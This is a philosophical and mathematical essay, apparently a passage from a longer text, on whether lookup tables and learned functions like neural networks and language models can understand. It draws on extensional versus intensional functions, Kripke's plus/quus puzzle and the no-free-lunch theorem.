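# Functions, lookup tables and machine understanding

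## The question and the two arguments built on it

In mathematics, a function assigns exactly one output to each input in a set called its domain. A machine can produce the outputs from a lookup table, which is a stored finite list of input-output pairs with a procedure for finding the entry for a given input. It can also follow a rule, a finite procedure that produces the output from the input. Philosophers have long argued over whether this difference bears on what a machine understands, and the argument now concerns AI systems that learn from examples.

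Two sealed boxes each have a keypad and a display. Someone types 7 × 8 into both, and both displays show 56. One box contains a table of the 144 products from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and a mechanism that finds the entry in row 7, column 8. The other starts at zero and adds 7 eight times, using no stored products.

The two boxes hold the same function over the 144 pairs of numbers in the table, because every input leads to the same output in both, but not over a larger domain. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a table like this to illustrate the limits of retrieval. The table has no entry for 13 × 12, whereas a system with a procedure for combining numbers should do better. We can't tell which domain is meant just from seeing both boxes display 56.

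It is harder to say whether either box understands multiplication. The adding box is a pocket calculator, and Diehl, in *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart*, takes it as plain that calculators excel at arithmetic with no grasp of number theory (he then makes the same claim about language models and words). That counts against the tempting view that the adding box understands multiplication a little and the table box not at all. Someone else might hold that both boxes understand multiplication as far as their domains reach, because understanding it is just getting the products right. Philosophers' accounts of understanding differ on whether it requires more than right answers.

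### Networks, training and language models

Looking inside the boxes shows which one uses the rule and which one uses the table. This doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody wrote a rule or typed in a table for it.

A neural network is a function made of many simple functions in a chain, each working on the output of the one before. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) lists the usual ones. A typical one multiplies its inputs by certain numbers and adds constants, and the next replaces every negative result with zero. The multipliers and constants are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. To set their values, engineers train the network on examples, each an input paired with the desired output. They measure how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, then shift every parameter slightly in the direction that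 reduces the average error, and repeat these steps in a procedure called gradient descent.

A network with a single parameter shows what the procedure leaves behind. Its output for an input *x* is *w* × *x*, *w* starts at 5, and the only training example has input 7 and desired output 56. The network's first output is 35, which is 21 too low. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × (35 − 56) × 7 = −294. Moving *w* against the slope by one hundredth of the slope's size raises it by 2.94 to 7.94, and the output becomes 55.58. A second step, calculated the same way, brings *w* to about 7.999. The network's output for 13, an input it was not trained on, is now almost exactly 104. The network has not stored the pair (7, 56), only a value of *w* close to 8.

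A network generalizes when it gives correct outputs for inputs outside the examples. Sufficiently large networks often generalize better than smaller ones. This is surprising because, as Davis explains in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, one would expect a network with more parameters than examples to reproduce the examples and output nonsense everywhere else.

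A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, is a function from a text to probabilities for the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, can be whole words or fragments. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of GPT-4, which receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given the text "7 × 8 =", a well-trained model should put most of the probability on "56". A program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce whole paragraphs. The program may pick at random, but the model assigns one list of probabilities to each text, so it is a function in the exact sense. Training examples come from ordinary writing, where any stretch of text can serve as an input and the token that actually followed it is the desired output. Developers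 usually add further training that rewards the answers they prefer.

### The deflating argument

One line of reasoning runs from the way such a system learns to the conclusion that it understands nothing.

1. A learned system is at bottom a table of its training examples, perhaps smoothed so that it also gives outputs for inputs near them.
2. A table understands nothing.
3. Therefore the learned system understands nothing.

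The economist Brad DeLong comes close to the smoothed version in *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs* (2025). He treats a language model as a function from strings of words to continuations. Almost every string of moderate length is unique, so a user's exact words will seldom have appeared in the training data. On his account, the model therefore interpolates, averaging the continuations of word-sequences close to the prompt. He concludes that the result is a summary of what people typically say in similar situations, and that it falls short of thinking.

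Tim Smithers (2025) argued for the same conclusion in the thread *repetition vs intelligence* on the Humanist mailing list. He wrote that ChatGPT has only statistics of patterns among text tokens, and he compared it to a talking parrot. He accepts that machines can understand. About twenty years earlier, he and a doctoral student had built a language system for a robot, and he says the system enabled the robot to understand a small artificial language that people whistled or played on a xylophone. His case against ChatGPT therefore depends entirely on his account of how ChatGPT works.

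Some evidence supports the first premise. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which researchers trained networks on millions of examples with random labels. There was no principle to learn, but the networks still came to reproduce the labels. A network can therefore store a very large table. These experiments don't establish whether a given network has done so, and Millière and Buckner conclude that language models do more than retrieve.

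To support the second premise, they describe a student who finds the answer key to a test online and copies it. Nobody would take the score as a sign of intelligence. They report that most philosophers say the same of Ned Block's imagined program, which converses by looking up every reply in a complete table.

The meaning of "table" can change from one premise to the next. On the weakest reading, calling a system a table only describes its input-output pairs. Yetman notes that a table can also realize any function with a finite domain, so in this sense the adding box is a table too if its keypad stops at 12, and so is a schoolchild asked only for those 144 products. The first premise is then true of every system with finitely many inputs, but the second is no longer appealing because it would count against the child. On the strict reading, a table stores the pairs and retrieves them. The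 table box and the student with the answer key both fit that reading.

Yetman finds the same ambiguity in a well-known description of language models as systems that haphazardly stitch together sequences of words from their training data. The description may refer to the task of producing words in line with their statistics in a body of text, which leaves open how the model does it. Or it may mean that the model's method is to draw at random on a stored table.

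With smoothing, a table can also produce correct outputs that it doesn't store. Suppose someone erases the entry for 7 × 8 from the table box and adds a mechanism that fills gaps by averaging the neighbouring entries. It finds 7 × 7 = 49 and 7 × 9 = 63, and displays the correct answer, 56. Yetman discusses a comparable device for translation, which sorts words by the pairs of letters they contain. It stores the French for "cat" and "kitten". Given the new word "kitty", which shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten" and nothing with "cat", it returns *chaton*. In his view, the device is comparing the input with stored representations of features, and anyone who describes a language model this way already grants that it does more than look things up.

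The most technical defence of the smoothed table comes from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that if the training steps are small enough, the output *y* of the trained network for an input *x* is approximately

*y* = Σ *aᵢ* *K*(*x*, *xᵢ*) + *b*

where the sum runs over the training examples *xᵢ*. The term *K*(*x*, *xᵢ*) measures how similar *x* is to the example, *aᵢ* is a weight, and *b* is the output the network gave before training. Two inputs are similar in this sense if small changes to the parameters move both outputs in the same way, added up over the whole course of training. An ordinary kernel machine stores examples and compares each new input with them, and Domingos describes a network's parameters as the training examples laid on top of one another. He takes this to cast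 doubt on the common view that networks discover new ways of representing their data. He does not go on to discuss understanding.

The formula also covers the network with one parameter, although the description sounds like a smoothed table. For the input 13, that network gave 5 × 13 = 65 before training. Training adds 39, for a total of 104, and in Domingos's formula the whole 39 comes from the similarity between 13 and the single example, 7. A machine that multiplies by eight thus satisfies the description, and it is doubtful that the comparison with the student who has the answer key helps us much in understanding such a machine. Domingos acknowledges that, unlike in ordinary kernel machines, *aᵢ* and *b* here vary with the input. Courtois and colleagues find this dependence hard to interpret. They argue that the exact result of the proof is that the network's *rate of change* at each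 moment of training has the form of a kernel machine.

The inference often depends on the word "just". Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, observes that a central component of language models is a form of kernel smoothing, a long-familiar way of averaging over nearby data. In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* he describes two reactions to this fact. One is that it is just kernel smoothing, and the other is astonishment that kernel smoothing can do all that.

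Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, make a similar point against comparing language models to databases, blurry images of the web and library card catalogues. They agree that Wikipedia cannot think, but note that it cannot translate or diagnose patients either. They took a sports report on the day it appeared, when it was too new to be in the training data, replaced most of its content words with invented ones, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate it. From "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" the model recovered 88 receptions for 884 yards, though it named the wrong football teams. They call this pattern matching, which they regard as an ingredient of intelligence. The example is hard to explain with a strict table. A defender of the smoothed table could still claim it, but only by using "smoothed" very broadly.

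The meaning of "understand" can also shift. Smithers denies that ChatGPT understands, partly because he thinks it has no mechanism for representing knowledge or reasoning with it. The adding box has no such mechanism either. A table fails this standard, but so do many rules, so the failure isn't specific to tables. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes a similar point about representation. A system that memorizes its data can represent something if that only means carrying information about it, but memorization may rule out representation if representation requires robust models of the world.

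### The inflating argument

The opposite line of reasoning starts from the outputs and takes no interest in how the system arrives at them.

1. A function is nothing over and above its input-output pairs.
2. So a system that produces the right pairs has the function.
3. Understanding requires nothing more than having the right function.
4. Therefore a system that produces the right pairs understands.

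Gabriel Egan, replying to Smithers, defended the conclusion without setting out the premises about functions. He was arguing against John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person in a room who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following an instruction book. Egan (2025) argued in *repetition vs intelligence* that if fluent speakers find the replies meaningful and appropriate, then the room as a whole is dealing in meanings, and so is a language model. He added that no single neuron in a brain understands anything either. He sees no real difference between a machine that seems to understand meanings and one that does.

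By this argument, if the adding box understands the products of numbers up to 12, the table box does too, because both produce the same pairs over that range. Some people will reject a premise to avoid this conclusion, and others will accept it.

The meaning of "function" matters in the move from the first premise to the second. In the first, it means a set of pairs, which mathematicians can discuss without reference to a machine. Saying that a *system* has the function may mean only that its outputs match the pairs, or it may mean that the system can work them out. One commenter in the discussion *deep learning is function approximation* complained that the usual description of networks as "function approximators" glosses over how they compute the function, and proposed "approximative function calculators" instead. Both boxes have the function in the sense that their outputs match the pairs,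 but only the adding box can work out a product.

The choice of which input-output pairs to test also matters. Egan's fluent speakers have read only some replies and found them good, but the second premise concerns a system that produces the right output for every input in the domain, including inputs nobody has tried. A tester who never goes beyond 12 × 12 will likewise find no fault with the table box.

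"Nothing more is needed" also has two readings. It can mean that the right outputs are enough evidence of understanding, or that understanding consists in producing them. Egan ends by asking what makes Smithers think that he, Egan, understands English, since the two have never met and each has only the other's messages to go on. That is a fair point about evidence, because people usually credit one another with understanding on the basis of outputs alone. The third premise, however, is about what understanding consists in. The student with the answer key also produces the right outputs, and a teacher who saw only the test paper would have good evidence that the student understood the material, but would be wrong.

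## A function as a set of pairs and as a rule

In 1748 Leonhard Euler defined a function as a formula made up of a variable and constants, such as *x*² + 3*x*. By 1755 he had loosened this, calling one quantity a function of others if it changes when they change. Mathematicians were then arguing over the shapes a vibrating string can take, some of which no single formula seemed to describe. In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet wrote that *y* can be a function of *x* without following one law throughout, and even if no mathematical operations lead from *x* to *y*. He wrote this only about continuous functions (roughly, those whose graphs have no jumps), and historians still dispute how much credit he deserves for the modern definition. In 1888 Richard Dedekind dropped the requirement that functions relate numbers.

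The wider notion of a function includes functions with no known formula. For example, each day has exactly one highest temperature at a given weather station, so the highest temperature there is a function of the date.

Twentieth-century mathematicians restated the idea in terms of sets. A function is a set *f* of ordered pairs in which no input occurs with two different outputs, so if (*x*, *y*) and (*x*, *z*) both belong to *f*, then *y* = *z*. The set {(1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9)} is a function, but {(1, 1), (1, 2)} is not. Two functions are identical exactly when they contain the same pairs. Logicians call this notion of a function extensional because only the pairing of inputs with outputs matters (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lambda Calculus*, 2012).

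### Church's functions as rules

The American logician Alonzo Church used the older idea of a function. In a 1941 book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The λ-Calculus and Type Theory*, he defined a function as a rule of correspondence for obtaining a value from a given argument. His lambda calculus is a notation for such rules. The expression λ*x*[*x* + 1] stands for the rule "given *x*, produce *x* + 1". Applying it to 2 means replacing *x* with 2, which gives 2 + 1, or 3.

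The rule λ*x*[(*x* + 2) − 1] also turns 2 into 3, and it agrees with λ*x*[*x* + 1] on every other number. As sets of pairs, they are the same function. In Church's calculus, however, nobody can show that the two expressions denote the same function without a further principle, and they do seem to be different rules, since one adds 2 and then subtracts 1, while the other only adds 1. Church's functions are functions in intension, and the sets of pairs are functions in extension. Logicians can also make the calculus extensional by adding a law under which rules with the same pairs count as the same function.

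Unlike a set of pairs, a rule can take itself as input. For example, the rule λ*x*[*x*] returns whatever it is given, including itself. To do the same, a set of pairs would have to contain a pair whose first member is the set itself, and the usual axioms of set theory forbid this.

Philosophers of language use the word "intensional" differently. For them, two functions have the same intension if they agree in every possible world. "The highest mountain on earth" and "the highest mountain in the Himalayas" both pick out Everest, but they would pick out different mountains if one outside the Himalayas were taller. Adding 1 and adding 2 then subtracting 1 give the same result in every possible world, because arithmetic is presumably the same in all of them. The two rules therefore have the same intension in this sense, and philosophers call the difference between them *hyperintensional*. The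 argument about tables depends on differences of this finer kind, such as the one between the table box and the adding box.

### One function with two rules, two formulas with one table

A program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* by starting at zero and adding 1, then 2, and so on up to *n*, or by computing *n*(*n* + 1)/2. For *n* = 100, both methods give 5,050, but the first takes a hundred additions, while the formula takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving.

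It takes a proof to show that adding the numbers from 1 to *n* always gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2, since no amount of testing covers infinitely many cases. If you write the numbers from 1 to *n* in a row and the same numbers backwards below them, each of the *n* columns adds up to *n* + 1. The two rows together therefore add up to *n*(*n* + 1), and one row is half of that. A short proof like this is not guaranteed for programs in general, and no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function.

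Sorting is the textbook example in computing. Every correct sorting program turns a given list into the same sorted list, so all of them have the same set of pairs. Lecturers at the Chennai Mathematical Institute use this to explain why programmers also need an intensional notion of a function. To sort a million names, a simple method that inserts each name into its place among the earlier ones makes about 250 billion comparisons on average. A method that sorts small groups and merges them makes about 20 million, so it finishes noticeably sooner.

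The reverse also happens. On the domain {0, 1}, the formulas *x* and *x*² both give this table:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |

The formulas *x* and *x*² give different functions when the domain includes 2, because at 2 *x* gives 2 and *x*² gives 4. So asking whether two formulas give the same function only makes sense once the domain is fixed.

Sets of pairs have an exact test of identity, but there is no agreed test for whether two procedures are the same rule. Renaming the variable surely makes no difference, so λ*x*[*x* + 1] and λ*y*[*y* + 1] are the same rule, as they are in Church's calculus. It is less clear whether *n*(*n* + 1)/2 and (*n* + 1)*n*/2 are one rule or two. The lack of an agreed test is a weakness in any theory on which understanding depends on the rule, since such a theory has to specify which differences between rules matter.

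### Pairs, table and program

The table in the first box is a physical record, in ink or electric charge, of the set of pairs for the 144 products. The set itself is an abstract object that takes up no space and can't contain a misprint. A program is a finite text of instructions that a person or machine can carry out, and it may produce outputs that nobody has written down.

On a finite domain, a complete table specifies the function completely, since it lists every pair. Together with its lookup mechanism, the table is also a program, which could be written as 144 lines of the form "if the inputs are 7 and 8, output 56". Looking up an entry is a finite procedure, so the table box follows a rule too. It differs from the adding box because somebody put all its outputs in beforehand.

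Some systems fall between a table and a rule. Since 7 × 8 equals 8 × 7, a designer could keep only the products in which the first number is no larger than the second. That leaves 78 entries and an instruction to swap the inputs where necessary. The designer has only partly replaced the table with a rule, because the program now contains one general fact about multiplication but still looks up every product.

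Programmers routinely combine a rule with a stored table of pairs. In 2012 a programmer named Dixon asked on a forum what a lecturer had meant by saying that table lookups can replace functions. One reply included a program for the Fibonacci numbers, which begin with 1 and 1 and continue with each number the sum of the two before it. If the program simply applies this rule to find the 35th number, it computes the 34th and the 33rd separately, even though computing the 34th already requires the 33rd. The same repetition occurs at each earlier step, and the total is more than nine million additions. If the program stores each result when it first computes it, it needs only 33 additions. After that run, it can look up these numbers in the table it built using the rule.

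A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that a table is finite while many functions have an infinite domain, so a table can replace only a function with finitely many inputs. For example, the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the sum from 1 to *n* for every *n*, but no stored table could contain all of these sums.

### Functions that no program computes

It might seem that every function has some rule behind it, even if nobody has found it yet. Counting shows otherwise.

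A program is a finite string of characters from a fixed alphabet. One can therefore put all possible programs in a list, the shortest first, with programs of equal length in alphabetical order. Now cross out every program that fails to return a natural number for some natural number. Those that remain are program 0, program 1, program 2 and so on, and every function on the natural numbers that has a program at all has one on this list. Suppose the list begins like this:

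| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 0 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Program 1 | 0 | **1** | 4 | 9 |
| Program 2 | 5 | 5 | **5** | 5 |
| Program 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | **8** |

We can define a new function *d* by going down the diagonal and adding 1 to each value. Its values begin 1, 2, 6, 9. Program 0 does not compute *d*, because it returns 0 for input 0, where *d* has the value 1. In the same way, every program *n* differs from *d* at input *n*, so *d* is not on the list and no program computes it. The same construction shows that no list can contain all the functions on the natural numbers. In this sense there are more functions than programs, although there are infinitely many of both.

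A program could compute *d* by finding program *n* on the list, running it on *n* and adding 1, if it could also make the list. To do that, it would have to cross out every program that runs forever on some input. If a procedure could always identify those programs, *d* would have a program, but it has none, as just shown. So no such procedure exists.

All this takes "rule" to mean "program", a reading that Church supported with an argument. In 1936 he proposed that the functions people can calculate step by step are exactly those definable in his calculus, which are also the functions that mathematicians call recursive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then considered two natural ways to widen the notion and found that each led only to functions already in the class. The counting argument holds even if he was wrong, because any language for writing down procedures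 yields only a list of finite texts.

A function cannot be the same thing as a rule for computing it, because *d* is a function and no rule computes it. This supports the opening premise of the inflating argument, that a function is just its set of pairs, but little about machines follows from that premise. Mathematicians can treat *d* as a definite set of pairs even though no machine will ever produce them all. A table can still compute *d* on any finite part of its domain. For example, a table with the entries 1, 2, 6 and 9 computes *d* for the inputs up to 3.

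### A table inside a loop

Children learn to add long numbers with a small table and a routine. The table has ten rows and ten columns and gives the sum of any two digits, from 0 + 0 = 0 to 9 + 9 = 18. To add 478 and 356, the child starts on the right:

1. 8 + 6 is 14. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. 7 + 5 is 12, and the carried 1 makes 13. Write 3 and carry 1.
3. 4 + 3 is 7, and the carried 1 makes 8. Write 8.

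The answer is 834. With enough paper, the same routine can add numbers of any length, so a hundred stored sums and a rule for carrying are enough to compute a function with infinitely many inputs.

The table can also include carrying. The carry is never more than 1, because the largest possible sum is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. A table with 200 entries can therefore give the digit to write and the carry to pass on for every combination of two digits and an incoming carry. The only thing left outside the table is an instruction to move one column to the left and look again. In binary notation, where the only digits are 0 and 1, eight entries are enough, and the adding circuits in many computers implement this eight-row table. The adding box from the beginning, which stores no products, may well contain such a table.

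Alan Turing's abstract machine of 1936 carries this to the limit. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its behaviour follows entirely from a finite table. Each row says what to write, where to move and which state to enter next, given the present state and the symbol under the head. Here is the complete table of a machine that adds 1 to a binary number, starting from the rightmost digit. It needs a single working state:

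| Symbol read | Symbol to write | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Move left and repeat |
| 0 | 1 | Stop |
| Blank | 1 | Stop |

Given 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 to their left to a 1, then stops. The tape now reads 1100 (twelve). Its table's three rows work for every binary number. Turing also showed that one fixed machine can imitate any other if someone writes that machine's table on its tape.

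Any program can be written as a finite table that a machine consults repeatedly, and any table lookup is a simple program. It is therefore better to ask what each table entry covers than to ask whether a system is a table or a rule. The table box stores one entry for each complete problem, while school addition stores entries for steps, which are combined to answer a new problem.

The deflating argument assumes that a table understands nothing. That premise is appealing because of cases like the student with the answer key, who has an entry for every question. Someone who adds 478 and 356 using memorized digit sums has no entry for that question, though one can truthfully describe the procedure as repeated table lookup. A language model also runs in a loop, one token at a time. Even if each pass through the model were a lookup, it would not follow that the whole process retrieves stored answers.

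### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists have a standard vocabulary for these differences, taken from David Marr's work on vision. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes his three levels of description. The computational level describes what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes how the system solves it, and the implementational level describes how the solution is physically realized.

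*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) describes the algorithmic level more exactly. If a function describes how a system gets from an input state to an output state, an algorithmic account gives the states in between and the steps that connect them. For 7 × 8, the adding box passes through 7, 14, 21 and so on up to 56, while the table box goes to row 7 and then to column 8. The two boxes are alike at the computational level up to 12 × 12. At the implementational level, either could be microchips, brass gears or a clerk with a pencil.

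The extensional notion of a function thus belongs to the computational level, and the intensional notion to the algorithmic level. The fit is loose, because Marr also wanted the computational level to explain why a system computes one function and not another. Some scientists, including the neuroscientist Pillow (2024), think he favoured that level too much over the other two.

The levels also depend on which problem one starts with. In school addition, retrieving 8 + 6 = 14 is one step of the algorithm, but someone who studies the child's memory can treat that step as a whole problem and ask what procedure the child uses to solve it. Similarly, earlier researchers disagreed about how trained networks do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, partly because they were describing the networks at different levels of abstraction. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*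 reports a common solution at a higher level and assigns that solution to Marr's computational level, even though the title calls it an algorithm.

### Does knowing the target function reveal how a network works?

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel reject the common claim that nobody knows how neural networks work. They argue that people know the mechanism because people designed and built these systems, and that people also know what the networks are for and which function each one is supposed to approximate. Nobody can predict everything a network will do, but the same is true of pendulums and databases, which experts still understand. In their view, the talk of mystery supports a story that helps to sell AI.

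According to one reply to the preprint, which uses Marr's terms, engineers do know the top level, because they chose the task, and the bottom level, because they chose the arithmetic. But they did not choose the procedure in the middle. For example, someone trying to beat a chess program gets no help from knowing that it plays chess or from having the computer on the table. Knowing that the program relies on memorized positions helps a great deal, because such a program will blunder once the game takes an unusual turn. A program that calculates exactly three moves ahead has a different weakness, since it misses any threat that takes four.

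Others had already made this distinction. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), we learn little about how a model predicts the next token from knowing that training rewards it for doing so. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2023 that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they see.

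Two small networks make the disagreement concrete. Both have the task of multiplying whole numbers from 1 to 12 by eight. The multiplying network is the earlier network with a single parameter, now set to exactly 8. The table network uses *r*, the usual operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input 7 it has a group of three units that together compute

*r*(*x* − 6) − 2*r*(*x* − 7) + *r*(*x* − 8)

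This equals 1 when *x* is 7 and 0 when *x* is any other whole number. The network multiplies the result by 56. It has eleven more groups like this, one for each other input from 1 to 12, with the multipliers 8, 16, 24 and so on up to 96, and it adds the outputs of all twelve. For any input from 1 to 12, only one group gives a nonzero output, so the sum is that group's stored product.

The two networks have the same target function and give the same outputs on all twelve inputs. Anyone can follow the arithmetic in every unit. But for the input 13, the multiplying network gives 104 and the table network gives 0. Someone who knows only the target function and how a single unit works can't tell which network they are looking at.

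Guest and colleagues could answer that engineers can learn this from the full list of parameters, which they have. That is true, and it is their best point. The parameters fix the output for 13 and for every other input, so nothing about the network is hidden. However, a list of parameters does not describe the procedure at a useful level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that, without some interpretation, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially: the numbers passing through it are the representations, and running it from input to output is the algorithm. Both small networks fit that description equally well. A reader can see the table in a network of 36 units by inspection, but understanding a network with billions of parameters takes research, and researchers are still working out what they can justifiably conclude from their observations.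 *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) borrows principles for this from neuroscience, which has long distinguished what a component represents from whether later components use that representation.

In passages that the reply quotes, the preprint also compares networks to databases and places whatever remains unknown in the data they store. The comparison leaves open how a network stores that data. A network that has seen more text than it can hold must compress it, and there are many ways to do so. In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang gave the example of a file of a million worked sums. The most compact replacement would probably be a calculator program. The table network holds twelve products and the multiplying network holds the number 8. Someone could call both compressed records of the eight times table but would still have to find out which one can handle 13.

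The dispute is partly over the word "understanding", as Guest and colleagues suggest when they complain that it has no technical meaning in these debates. They are right that ignorance of the middle level is no evidence of a mind. But that ignorance also leaves the deflating argument unsupported, because the claim that a network is only a table of its examples is a claim about the middle level.

The target function of the two small networks is 8 × *x*, but nobody can write down the target function of a language model. Its developers have a very large but finite set of examples, and many different functions fit all of them.

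## What a finite table leaves undetermined

Straight lines joining every pair of points marked on a circle divide it into regions. If no three lines cross at the same place, one point gives 1 region, two give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. Six points give 31, although most people would expect 32.

Each line adds one region, and each crossing adds one more. Six points have 15 lines between them. They also have 15 crossings, because any four points produce exactly one crossing and there are 15 ways to choose four points from six. With the original region, the total is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. Five points have 10 lines and 5 crossings, which makes 16 regions, so the doubling rule works up to five points and fails from six onward.

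Nothing in the first five entries favours 31 over any other number. Take the formula

2ⁿ⁻¹ + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5)

For *n* from 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the formula gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 whatever *c* is. For *n* = 6 the brackets multiply to 120, so *c* = −1/120 gives 31 and *c* = 1/120 gives 33. Infinitely many functions fit the five entries, so choosing one requires geometry.

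The problem remains when the domain is finite. A yes-or-no function of ten binary inputs has a table with 1,024 rows. Suppose 1,000 of them, nearly 98 per cent, are filled in. Each of the other 24 can still hold a 0 or a 1, so 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, functions fit the table. Even if only one row were empty, two functions would fit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general count as *kⁿ⁻ᵐ*, where *n* is the number of possible inputs, *k* the number of possible outputs and *m* the number of known rows.

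### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a problem about meaning. Everyone has worked out only finitely many sums. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone now asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" you have always meant a different function, quus, which Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, defines like this:

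- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

If the sceptic is right, you should have answered 5 to be consistent with what you meant by "+". Your past answers fit both functions, so they can't show which one you meant. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 but asks which fact about you made "+" mean plus.

You might recall learning to add by putting two heaps together and counting the result. The sceptic can treat "count" in the same way. Perhaps by "count" you meant "quount", which gives 5 whenever one of the heaps has 57 or more items.

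Another answer is that you were disposed to say 125 even before anyone asked. One of Kripke's objections is that your dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are so long that you would die before you had read them. Another is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 724 to 478 + 356. If what people mean depends only on how they would answer, this person means a function for which 724 is correct, and has made no mistake.

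Kripke argues that pointing to a machine doesn't help either. A machine has finitely many parts, and they wear out. If an old adding machine shows 5 for 68 + 57, it might be a broken adder or a working quadder. To decide, one has to know which function the designer meant, and the sceptic will question that too.

The construction of a machine or a trained network does determine what it will do next, even though its past outputs do not. To compute quus, the adding box from the beginning would need a part that checks for numbers of 57 or more, and anyone who opens the box can look for it. Kripke's problem is a different one, about what would make an output right or wrong.

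### Can anything rule out quus?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, philosophers have most often discussed two direct answers. One reduces meaning to dispositions, and the other treats it as a basic fact that needs no explanation in other terms. The second may be true, but it doesn't help anyone tell which people or machines mean plus.

Defenders of dispositional accounts of meaning usually idealize the dispositions. They say you mean plus if you would give the sum of any two numbers, given unlimited time and memory and no mistakes. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with unlimited memory would say, and that we can't tell which answers are mistakes without first knowing which function the person meant.

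The objection from memory is weaker than it looks. Simon Blackburn pointed out in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) that a fragile glass, though small and finite, is disposed to break under endlessly many different blows. Likewise, a child who has learned the school routine for addition is disposed to get each column right, however many columns there are.

The objection about slips is harder to meet. A defender can say that the person who wrote 724 would correct it if someone pointed out the missing carry. But people also accept wrong corrections, and we again have to know which function they meant before we can call those corrections wrong. *An Essay on Saul Kripke's "Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language"* argues that Kripke's criticisms defeat a strict version of the dispositional account but not a looser one.

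Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus. Kripke answered that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function a person means. David Lewis avoided this objection in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). On his view, some functions are objectively more natural than others, and a function's naturalness is part of what *makes* it the one a person means.

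Lewis's appeal to naturalness handles quus well, but people sometimes mean functions whose rule changes at some point. A car park may charge £2 an hour up to a maximum of £20. A driver who has never stayed longer than three hours can still mean that capped price by "the fee", so other facts about the driver must be able to outweigh naturalness. The length of a definition is also not enough to measure naturalness, because it depends on which words are basic. Let quus* be the function that gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise. For someone whose basic words are "quus" and "quus*", plus needs a two-part definition. Lewis therefore needs a ranking that doesn't depend on language, and not everyone believes there is one.

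Kripke also described a sceptical solution, which stops looking for a fact that makes it true that Jones means addition. It instead explains meaning through people's practice of saying that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough. This position often goes under Kripke's name, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that he endorsed neither the sceptical argument nor the solution. He was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

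The solution describes fairly well how teachers decide that a pupil can add. But even a whole community has worked out only finitely many sums, so its agreement also fits quus. If everyone began to answer 5, nobody would object. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* accepts much of this and explains meaning by agreement in dispositions, without any standard of correctness. That is a serious drawback in arithmetic, where most of us think that everybody could get the same sum wrong.

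Kripke's puzzle was originally about people. A child has seen only finitely many sums when her teacher decides that she can add. Anyone who argues that a network can't have grasped addition because it has seen only finitely many examples must say the same of the child. If people and machines differ here, they differ in how they go beyond their examples.

### No free lunch

Suppose a learner has the 1,000 known rows of the ten-input table and must fill in the other 24. In each empty row, half of the 16,777,216 remaining functions have a 1 and half have a 0, so either answer matches half of the functions. Averaged over all these functions, any learner therefore gets 12 of the 24 rows right. This holds for a learner that copies the most similar known row and for one that works out the most plausible answer and writes the opposite.

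This is a case of the no-free-lunch theorem. If we weight all possible functions equally and score learners only on inputs they haven't seen, every learner has the same average accuracy, which is 50 per cent for yes-or-no functions. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that every situation in which a method does well has an inverse in which it does equally badly.

More sophisticated statistics can't solve this problem. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each function and rules out those that the data contradict. If all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions start out equally probable, the 16,777,216 that remain after 1,000 rows are still equally probable, and each empty row is still equally likely to hold either value.

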